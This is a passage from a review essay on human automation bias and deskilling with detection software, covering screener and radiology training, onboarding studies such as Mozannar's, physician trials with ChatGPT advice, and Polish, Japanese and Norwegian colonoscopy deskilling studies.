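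The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers at the two airports had also developed X-Ray Tutor and ran the test inside it, so the people who trained with it already knew the screen layout. For the comparison groups, the researchers relied on the airports' reports of how long screeners had practised. More important for this subject, the test measured screeners' skill without a detector. That skill ought to help a screener judge alarms, but nobody checked whether the trained screeners dismissed fewer true alarms or found more of the bombs that a detector misses.

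Radiology residents have also learned from software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, review a small trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. One group studied alone, one used detection software and one worked with an expert, and their average scores afterwards were 38, 52 and 54 out of 100. The groups were too small for the two-point difference between software and expert to be meaningful, but both groups scored much higher than the residents who studied alone. In a larger trial at several hospitals, residents spent 18 months learning to diagnose thyroid nodules. Those who trained with software became more accurate than those who had conventional training, and so did residents who received specialist training without software.

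These trials suggest that software can replace some of an expert's teaching time. But residents who learn from a program may also learn its mistakes, and their scores on an ordinary mix of cases would hardly show this. Li and colleagues also describe a tool that recommends reference material while trainees write reports. It cut the time per case by 162 seconds and improved the graded accuracy of reports by 14%. These gains might last only while trainees are using the tool, so they would have to be tested without it to see what they had learned.

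### Courses and selection for face comparison

Practice may do less for people who compare faces. The passport officers described earlier used face recognition software every day and were no better than students at checking its candidate lists. Professional courses teach facial anatomy and how to compare faces feature by feature. Alice Towler and colleagues tested several such courses in a 2019 study. Short courses did not make people more accurate, and three-day courses brought small gains at best.

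An alternative to training is to hire people who are already exceptionally good at the task. People differ widely in their ability to recognise and compare faces, and researchers call those at the top of the range super-recognisers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that applicants get 80% of face comparisons right on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. An employer who could identify the best tenth with certainty would hire people who average 94%. With a more realistic test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance at work, the people hired would average 87%. A training course would need to raise average accuracy by 7 percentage points to match the realistic test.

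Selection can't help an organisation that has to keep its present staff. It also doesn't address how people respond to software, because the usual tests measure how well they compare faces without its advice. A gifted recogniser might still change their standard for calling two faces the same when told that they match, as the volunteers in the labelling experiment did. An employer could test for this by adding a round with imperfect software. To find out whether courses and selection together work better than either alone, a researcher would have to give the course to a random half of the gifted applicants and a random half of the others.

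### Teaching where one program fails

Onboarding tries to teach operators when to trust the software. In the earlier arithmetic, overriding was worthwhile because the operator knew to follow the software on ordinary images but not on unusual ones. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this kind of knowledge with examples. Crowd workers answered questions about short texts with help from a program. In the teaching phase, they worked through selected questions, learned after each one whether they and the program had been right, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the program.

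About half of the workers worked out where the program failed, and these workers did better afterwards. The lesson may have helped them, or they may have been the more able half. Either way, examples alone left the other half with a wrong idea of the program. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore developed a method that automatically finds the pattern of failures and describes it in words. They tested it by asking people whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. A detector gave its answer, drew a box around any light it found and showed a confidence score.

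The method starts by recording what people do without training. Twenty-five participants judged images alone and then with the detector. For each image, the researchers could then compare the human's and the detector's answers with the correct one, and they knew whether people tended to press a button marked "Use AI".

Next, a program called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, so it gives similar lists to images with similar content. Each list is like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. The method adds the detector's output to each position.

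An algorithm then searches this map for regions in which people should change their habits. Each region has a centre *c*, a radius *γ* and a set of weights *w*, which make some features count more than others. An image with position *e* and detector output *a* belongs to the region if

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*,

which means that its weighted distance from the centre is less than the radius. Each region also carries an instruction, either to use the detector's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm chooses regions by their gain:

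gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the instruction.

Suppose a region contains 100 images of roads at night. If people now make 30 errors on them and the detector makes 18, the instruction "use the detector" has a gain of 12. If the detector instead makes 40 errors and people working alone make 25, the better instruction is "ignore the detector", with a gain of 5. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and one instruction should be right for most of its images. After finding a region, the algorithm updates its estimate of people's habits and searches for the next one. It found ten regions for the road images.

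Trainees can't learn a region from its coordinates, so a large language model describes it. The model first receives captions of 15 images from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a short description of what distinguishes the inside images. The method then finds two counterexamples, the outside image that fits the description best and the inside image that fits it worst, and the model revises the description. In one case, the first version described highways at night in various weather. A busy city street was a counterexample, and after two revisions the description specified a clear, uncongested highway.

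Each lesson covers one region. The trainee judges a typical image from it with the detector's answer on the screen and learns whether they and the detector were right. The trainee then sees the description, the instruction, a gallery of images from the region, and how accurate people and the detector are on them. At the end, the program repeats the lessons the trainee got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues compared several versions, with 50 participants in each group. All participants, including those without lessons, first read a card that gave the detector's overall accuracy and some of its weak spots, such as an accuracy of only 62% on images with one to four traffic lights.

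| Condition | Correct answers | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| People with the detector, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Examples and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Full lessons, then instructions on screen | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Instructions on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

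The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 20 images. No other version differed reliably from having no lessons. Participants also worked faster and pressed the button more often, so the lessons did not succeed by making people suspicious of the detector in general. However, the averages combine images the detector got right with images it got wrong, and the third column omits people who reached the same answer as the detector without pressing the button.

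Mozannar and colleagues argue that the gain came from more than practice, since examples and feedback alone produced no reliable improvement. But the results of the two kinds of lesson differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference could easily be chance. The simpler lessons, which had no written descriptions, also used regions from another algorithm, so even a clear difference would not show whether the regions or the descriptions had helped.

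A separate check raises doubts about whether the regions reflect real causes of failure. The researchers simulated people and a detector with known strengths and weaknesses, then used the algorithm to look for them. On road images, its regions matched the true ones hardly better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Yet applying ten of its regions to the real detector's output on new images gave an error rate of 17.8%, compared with about 21% for the detector alone. A region can apparently be useful without corresponding to any single cause of failure, but learning such a region does not teach a trainee why the detector fails.

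When participants who had taken the full lessons also saw the instructions on screen, they pressed the button far more often, and their accuracy was close to the detector's own. They may have begun following the instructions without examining the image, which would replace one form of automation bias with another. The difference from lessons alone is again too small to be sure it is real. In a second test, with multiple-choice questions in text, lessons did not improve accuracy (74.4% correct with them and 75.0% without). The researchers suggest this was because the language model's explanations already showed when its answers were uncertain.

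Participants took the test straight after the lessons, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a month later. They were also members of the public judging road scenes. A radiologist starts with much more knowledge of the images, which might make the lessons easier to apply or partly unnecessary. The regions are specific to one version of one detector, so if the manufacturer updates it, an instruction to ignore its output on city streets at night could become bad advice.

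### Experiencing a failure during practice

Operators can also learn about an aid's failures by experiencing them in training. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this in a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the aid by opening gauges and graphs, while also doing two small additional tasks. In an early experiment, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could be wrong. But they did not look at the gauges any more often while the aid was silent.

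In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then trained people to deal with faults that a diagnostic aid fails to report. All 24 engineering students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in the practice session, and the experimenter told them afterwards if they had overlooked one. In the test, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% (about eight people) overlooked this fault, compared with 18% (about two people) of those who had experienced misses in practice.

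The students who had only been warned later caught up. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of them overlooked it, against 18% of the others. They had apparently learned from a single real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In the simulator, an unreported fault soon pushes oxygen or pressure out of range, but operators who read images rarely learn what they have missed. A radiologist who has only been warned could therefore stay as vulnerable as those students were before the aid first failed them. Planned failures may help trainees more in image reading than in the control room where psychologists first tested them.

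Experience with misses did not help students catch the opposite error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of all the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a particular function of the aid, so training has to include failures of every main function. Operators working with image recognition therefore probably need practice with both false alarms, to learn to question a mark, and missed targets, to learn to search unmarked images.

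*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested responses to wrong diagnoses in a larger group of 88 students. The aid gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and gave half of them one at the beginning as well. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it (4.5%). The students with an early failure also checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis (97% compared with 92%) and did not take significantly longer. Their trust slowly recovered while the aid was working properly, but they kept checking.

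Some students saw five correct diagnoses between the two failures, and others saw 20. None of the 22 students who saw five followed the final wrong diagnosis, and two of the 22 who saw 20 did. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection wears off. Even the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, while an operator may work for months without noticing a failure.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to prove it wrong. Most of them seem to have looked at the gauges without taking in what they saw, as some of the British mammogram readers may have done with their images. Teaching people the steps of checking will not necessarily prevent this.

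The simulator's gauges are also easy to interpret, whereas a shadow on a mammogram is often ambiguous. Extra suspicion did little harm to students who could check the gauges, but it could lead a radiologist to reject correct output. The closest test with images comes from the road experiment, in which one group received only examples and feedback. This group saw the detector succeed and fail on real images and scored 80.4%, compared with 77.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

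### General courses about AI

AI literacy courses are the easiest training to organise because everyone can take the same one, whatever software they use. Most evaluations measure how confident participants feel or what they know afterwards. Two randomised trials with physicians come closer to measuring what happens when the advice is wrong, but both used written cases and advice from a chatbot, with no images.

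*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the first of these trials, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT.

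Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with correct recommendations and 73.3% with recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with errors, scores on those were about 28 points lower.

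Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more, or fewer. The trial does show that physicians can still be quite vulnerable after 20 hours of AI literacy training, even when it includes instruction in critical evaluation. Employers should not treat a certificate from such a course as proof that their staff will catch errors.

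The same team then tested a way to help physicians while they work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations alone or with two additions. The first was a note on how accurate the chatbot had been in standard tests. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light in the matching colour. The researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three other language models. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

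This result is promising for software design, but the physicians did not necessarily learn anything. The traffic light showed them which recommendations were doubtful, much as a second detector would help a screener when its results differed from the first's. If the other models made the same mistake as the chatbot, the light would be green and might make the physician more confident in a wrong answer. The trial also can't separate the effects of the general note and the traffic light, though only the traffic light distinguished good recommendations from bad ones.

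A proper test of AI literacy training would randomly assign people to take the course or not, then show both groups right and wrong advice. Medical schools have started to develop the teaching that such a test would need. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), for instance, second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. According to its abstract, studies of automation bias at this stage of medical education are still scarce.

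### A trial that could settle the matter

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned image readers to training against automation bias, though there have been calls for such training. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* calls targeted programmes in breast imaging essential, and mentions one in which senior residents present selected mistakes to junior ones for discussion. Paola Clauser's editorial on the British mammography experiment, which AuntMinnie summarises, calls for research on making radiologists more aware of the bias. Awareness is the easiest thing to teach, but the spacecraft experiments give little reason to expect that warning readers about the bias will help much.

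Breast screening would be a good place for the missing trial, because biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. Researchers could randomly assign half of the readers to practice unaided reading with feedback and, separately, a random half to a session on the typical failures of the program in use, so that some readers would receive both kinds of training, some only one and some neither. All would get the manufacturer's ordinary introduction, and readers not assigned to one of the trainings would spend the same time on an unrelated professional topic. This design would use every reader in both comparisons and show whether learning about failures helps only people who read well enough to act on it.

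A British reader study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, included something like the failure session. The manufacturer gave all 22 readers a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the program's decision and the true result. Every reader received this training, so the study can't show whether it worked. For a session about failures, the trainer would also need to choose the cases deliberately. If the program finds 73% of cancers, a set needs about 75 cancers to include 20 that it missed. The trainer would then have to tell readers how rare such misses are in practice.

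The test should use real errors made by the program, on images no reader has seen. Before the trial, radiologists could sort these errors into types, teach some of the types and hold back the rest. If readers improved only on the types they had studied, they would have learned something about the program. If they also improved on the others, they would probably have become better at searching or more willing to disagree with it. Every reader would judge one set of images with the program and a comparable set without it, in random order, both before and after the training.

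The trial must also be large enough to detect a small rise in mistaken overrides. Suppose the program is right on 90% of images and training raises the share of its errors that readers correct from 40% to 60%. The gain disappears if the share of correct answers that readers overturn rises by 2.2 percentage points, for example from 5% to 7.2%. If the program is right on 98% of images, a rise of 0.4 points cancels the gain.

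Such small increases are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, about 100 readings of the program's errors in each group would be enough to detect a rise in corrections from 40% to 60%. Detecting a rise in mistaken overrides from 5% to 7% would take about 2,200 readings per group of images on which the program was right. Both figures are for independent readings, and a real trial would need more because one person's readings resemble each other. A small experiment in which the program is wrong half the time could easily show the benefit of training and miss a harm that cancels it. The results should also list missed cancers and needless recalls separately, since they don't count as equally bad in screening.

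Counting cancers found in real patients would be more convincing than using test images, but a trial would need too many patients. If readers find 50 of the 60 cancers among every 10,000 women and training helps them find 55, a trial would need more than 300,000 women in each group to detect the difference. Test images are therefore the realistic choice for the main result, while records of daily work could show whether readers' overrides change in the same direction.

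The readers should take new versions of the test after six and twelve months without further training. By then they would have used the program every day, and each correct result might weaken their habit of checking the program's results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about how to design experiments on such repeated use. Another test after a software update would show whether readers notice that some of the failures they studied are gone and new ones have appeared.

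Airports could run part of this trial during ordinary shifts. They already project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so they could choose images that their own detector fails to flag and compare trained with untrained screeners. Screeners would not know which bags were part of the test, and they would face a real queue. Projected weapons would still be far more common than real ones, so the trial would only partly test whether screeners keep searching after thousands of harmless bags.

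## Studies of skill before and after the software arrives

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. To test this for image reading, researchers need to compare how well people work without the software before it arrives and after they have used it for a while. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, because many clinics routinely record how often their doctors find something.

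In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The endoscopist mainly looks for adenomas, which are benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them during the procedure. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining.

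The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It depends on the patients as well as on skill, and it can't show what share of patients with adenomas were identified, because nobody knows how many were missed. If the mix of patients stays similar and the rate falls by six percentage points, endoscopists find adenomas in 60 fewer people per 1,000. Many of these growths would never become dangerous, but higher detection rates are associated with fewer cancers later. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a ten-year follow-up of the Dutch screening programme that found this association even for cancers diagnosed more than four years after the examination. Doctors had often assumed that such late cancers grew from new polyps rather than missed ones.

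### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

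Working without the software, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). On days with the software, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%).

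The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. It is less clear how much the deskilling harmed patients. The endoscopists still found about six advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal than the rest, per 100 examinations, and they found six cancers before and eight after. The adenomas they no longer found may therefore have been mostly small. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods, too few to rule out a drop of almost half.

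The detection rate also left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancer too. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that these look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

### What else changed that winter

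All four centres received the software within three weeks of each other, and the study had no comparison centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed appointments for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

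Detection may have fallen because the new patients had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but this can explain little of the fall. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. Adjusting for the recorded differences hardly changed the result. However, the records lacked a reason for the examination in 35% of cases before and 40% after, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in why patients were examined.

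A shorter inspection would also lower the rate. The suspension may not have changed the total workload, since diagnostic patients replaced screening patients, but the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the tube. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap. She also notes that it is unclear from the paper whether the patients examined without the software in the second period were chosen at random.

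The results with the software on suggest that something lowered detection on all days, with or without the software. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, or by a factor of 1.21. An improvement of that size would have taken the Polish endoscopists from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. Hurried inspections or patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without the software. So would endoscopists becoming less thorough overall, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

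Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials may exaggerate the software's benefit. If the software makes endoscopists worse at unaided work, the unaided group in a trial may be worse than ordinary endoscopists. Zhou replies that one would have to check, for each trial, whether the unaided endoscopists had used such software before.

The fall was also very uneven, as the published counts for each centre show.

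| Centre | Unaided detection before | Unaided detection after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Without Centre 3, the rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Some of the drop at Centre 3 may be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period has probably been lucky and will tend to have a lower rate in the next. This would explain why rates fell most at the centres where they had been high, but not why the average of all four centres fell. The decline was also concentrated among a few people. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few people, this difference could have many causes, including the centres where they worked and the patients they saw.

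If the software did cause the fall, it probably changed what endoscopists did more than what they knew. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change within a few months for other reasons. By the same argument, they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. In the data, each endoscopist averaged only 39 examinations with the software. The researchers suspect that people who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. An eye-tracking experiment they cite found that endoscopists' eyes moved less while the software was on, but this doesn't show that the habit persists when it is off.

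Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They describe the change as "skill reallocation", meaning that endoscopists might watch less closely for polyps because the software does so, and concentrate on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. If so, some other part of their work should have improved. The Polish data show no such improvement, though they include few measures that could detect one.

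In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors said that they had meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies must now establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly treats results from a single before-and-after comparison as a signal to investigate.

### Three years in Yokohama

The results from a Japanese hospital look very different. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53. The hospital had installed software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) identify the hospital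 as Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital in an earlier conference abstract, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*.

Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that changes after every examination. In a simple version with a target rate of 25%, the total rises by 0.75 when the endoscopist finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 when they do not. At the target rate, the gains and losses cancel out. A curve that climbs more and more steeply means detection is improving, and one that turns downwards means it has dropped below the target.

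The researchers grouped the endoscopists by the detection rate each had before the software arrived. Those who had started at 25% or above improved both in rooms with the software and in rooms without it. Those who had started lower improved only with the software, and their unaided detection did not change noticeably. So the endoscopists who most needed to improve don't seem to have learned anything from the software that they could use without it.

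Three years is a more realistic period than three months, but endoscopists may improve with practice in that time, which could hide a loss caused by the software. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of similar endoscopists who never used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that the study covered a single hospital, that some of the researchers had helped develop the software, and that no beginners took part. The editorial also says, mistakenly, that the decline in the Polish study was largest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists in that study were experienced.

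A letter from Oxford researchers, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists in the rooms without software found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths, but it is hard to believe that this made them miss half of the cancers, which are usually much easier to see than a small polyp. Perhaps more patients with cancer went to the rooms without software, and the matching did not correct for this. In the randomised trials that Zhou cites, by contrast, endoscopists found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients examined with software and 11.5% of those examined without it.

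The letter also points out that a high detection rate has probably been a sign of good care because only a thorough endoscopist could achieve one. Software can raise the rate by marking tiny adenomas already in view, without making the inspection more thorough. A clinic that wants to know how carefully its endoscopists work should therefore look at the rate with the software off.

### After the software is switched off for good

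*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists worked first without software, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of the 5,013 examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

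| Phase | Inexperienced endoscopists | Experienced endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With the software | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). The group seems to have kept about half of the gain after its removal, but the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), or practically no change, after adjusting for differences between endoscopists but not between patients. Patients in the last phase were older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Endoscopists find more polyps in such patients, so the change in patients could hide a small loss of skill. Among the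 experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse. Their confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If the software only makes people less attentive on their unaided days, the effect could disappear once they stop using it altogether. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies and was senior author on the Polish one, so the disagreement is not simply between rival teams.

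Two other differences could matter. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed small adenomas, it would hardly detect the same loss in Norway. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Some endoscopists disliked its sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues think the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use its advice. If they paid little attention to the software, it was less likely to erode their skill.

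There seems to be no similar published before-and-after study of radiologists. The colonoscopy results may not apply to radiology, because an endoscopist must move the camera while searching, whereas a radiologist receives finished images. Radiologists can also return to an image after seeing the software's marks, which gives them more opportunity both to do their own reading and to skip it.

### Trainees who have never worked without it

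Trainees who always see the software's answer may never acquire the skill that an experienced endoscopist can lose. A before-and-after study can't detect this, because they have no earlier skill to compare with. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with the software with trainees who learned without it, and test both groups with the software off.

Most of the available measurements compare performance with and without the software, rather than operators' own skill before and after it arrives. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomised trials that made this comparison. Better detection with the software on benefits the trainees' patients, but it doesn't show what the trainees have learned. According to an editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection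 across all skill levels*, the software could be a crutch that hides a lack of skill until someone takes the software away.

The Norwegian study is somewhat reassuring because the inexperienced endoscopists were no worse afterwards. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so they had learned the basics without the software. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. On average, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and they might have improved in that time without the software. The Yokohama study excluded examinations by novices, so neither study shows what happens to people who use the software from their first day.

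In radiology, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* tested ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. The residents recorded their own assessment of each breast and, four weeks later, reviewed it with the software's output. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Their sensitivity for suspicious findings, judged against two experts, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of this increase may have come from looking a second time, because no group reviewed its readings without the software. The researchers also didn't test whether the residents later read new mammograms better on their own.

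Trainees might also learn the software's errors, though so far this is only a fear. Levartovsky and Kopylov report that software improves the detection of serrated lesions less than that of ordinary adenomas, so serrated lesions would be a good test case. A trainee who learns what a polyp looks like mainly from the boxes on the screen would see few boxes around serrated lesions and might come to regard them as normal. If so, trainees taught with the software should miss more serrated lesions when working alone than trainees taught without it, even if both groups find equally many adenomas. Levartovsky and Kopylov also worry that trainees will learn to look for boxes instead of searching the lining systematically.

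### Unaided days, first readings and tests

The remedy proposed most often is regular work with the software off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want unaided sessions for trainees, along with teaching on serrated lesions and formal tests of competence. The letters report no trials of these measures.

The Polish centres had, in effect, already tried simple alternation. In the second period, 47% of examinations took place without the software. If the software caused the decline, working without it almost half the time did not prevent that decline. In Yokohama, where half the rooms had no software, unaided detection did not decline. What happens in the unaided sessions may therefore matter more than alternating. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp on a day without software usually doesn't find out. A clinic could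 provide feedback by recording the video, running the software on it afterwards and showing the endoscopist what it marked.

A second proposal is to have operators record their own reading before they see the software's output. This suits radiology better than colonoscopy, where the endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on finding lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that viewing the software's marks after a first reading adds 78 seconds per scan, while viewing them from the start saves 11 seconds. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no difference. For a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day, an extra 78 seconds per scan would add 52 minutes to the day.

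According to the meta-analysis, radiologists preserve their skills by reading images before they see the software's marks. This is plausible because they continue to practise, but only a later test without the software could confirm it. A radiologist in a hurry may also give the first reading little attention, knowing that the marks will follow. The residents in the mammography study read first, but they were in an experiment and nobody was waiting for their reports. Software that shows its output only on request might be a compromise. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) included this arrangement in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, in which eight residents scored chest X-rays.

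Clinics could also monitor unaided performance. Van de Sande and colleagues want them to report results with and without the software separately, so that good assisted results don't hide a decline in unaided skill. But detection rates vary a great deal by chance. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single endoscopist by the usual statistical standards, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the software arrived and another 820 from after. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. Clinics can therefore use routine records to detect a decline across a large department, but not in one person unless the decline is drastic.

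A test on recorded images or videos would need fewer cases, because every operator would see the same ones and the examiners would know what they contain. It could also include many examples of what the software tends to miss. But it would test only endoscopists' recognition, because someone else moved the camera. Clinics can check their other skills in other ways. Zhou's hospital, for example, monitors withdrawal times as well as detection rates and works with endoscopists whose detection is low.

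In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors mention techniques from behavioural science such as cognitive forcing, which makes people think through a decision before they accept advice. They say that research must first confirm that there is an effect to treat.

### When a loss of unaided skill matters

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' hospital network. About three-quarters said they used the software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, so a decline in their unaided detection would directly affect few of their patients.

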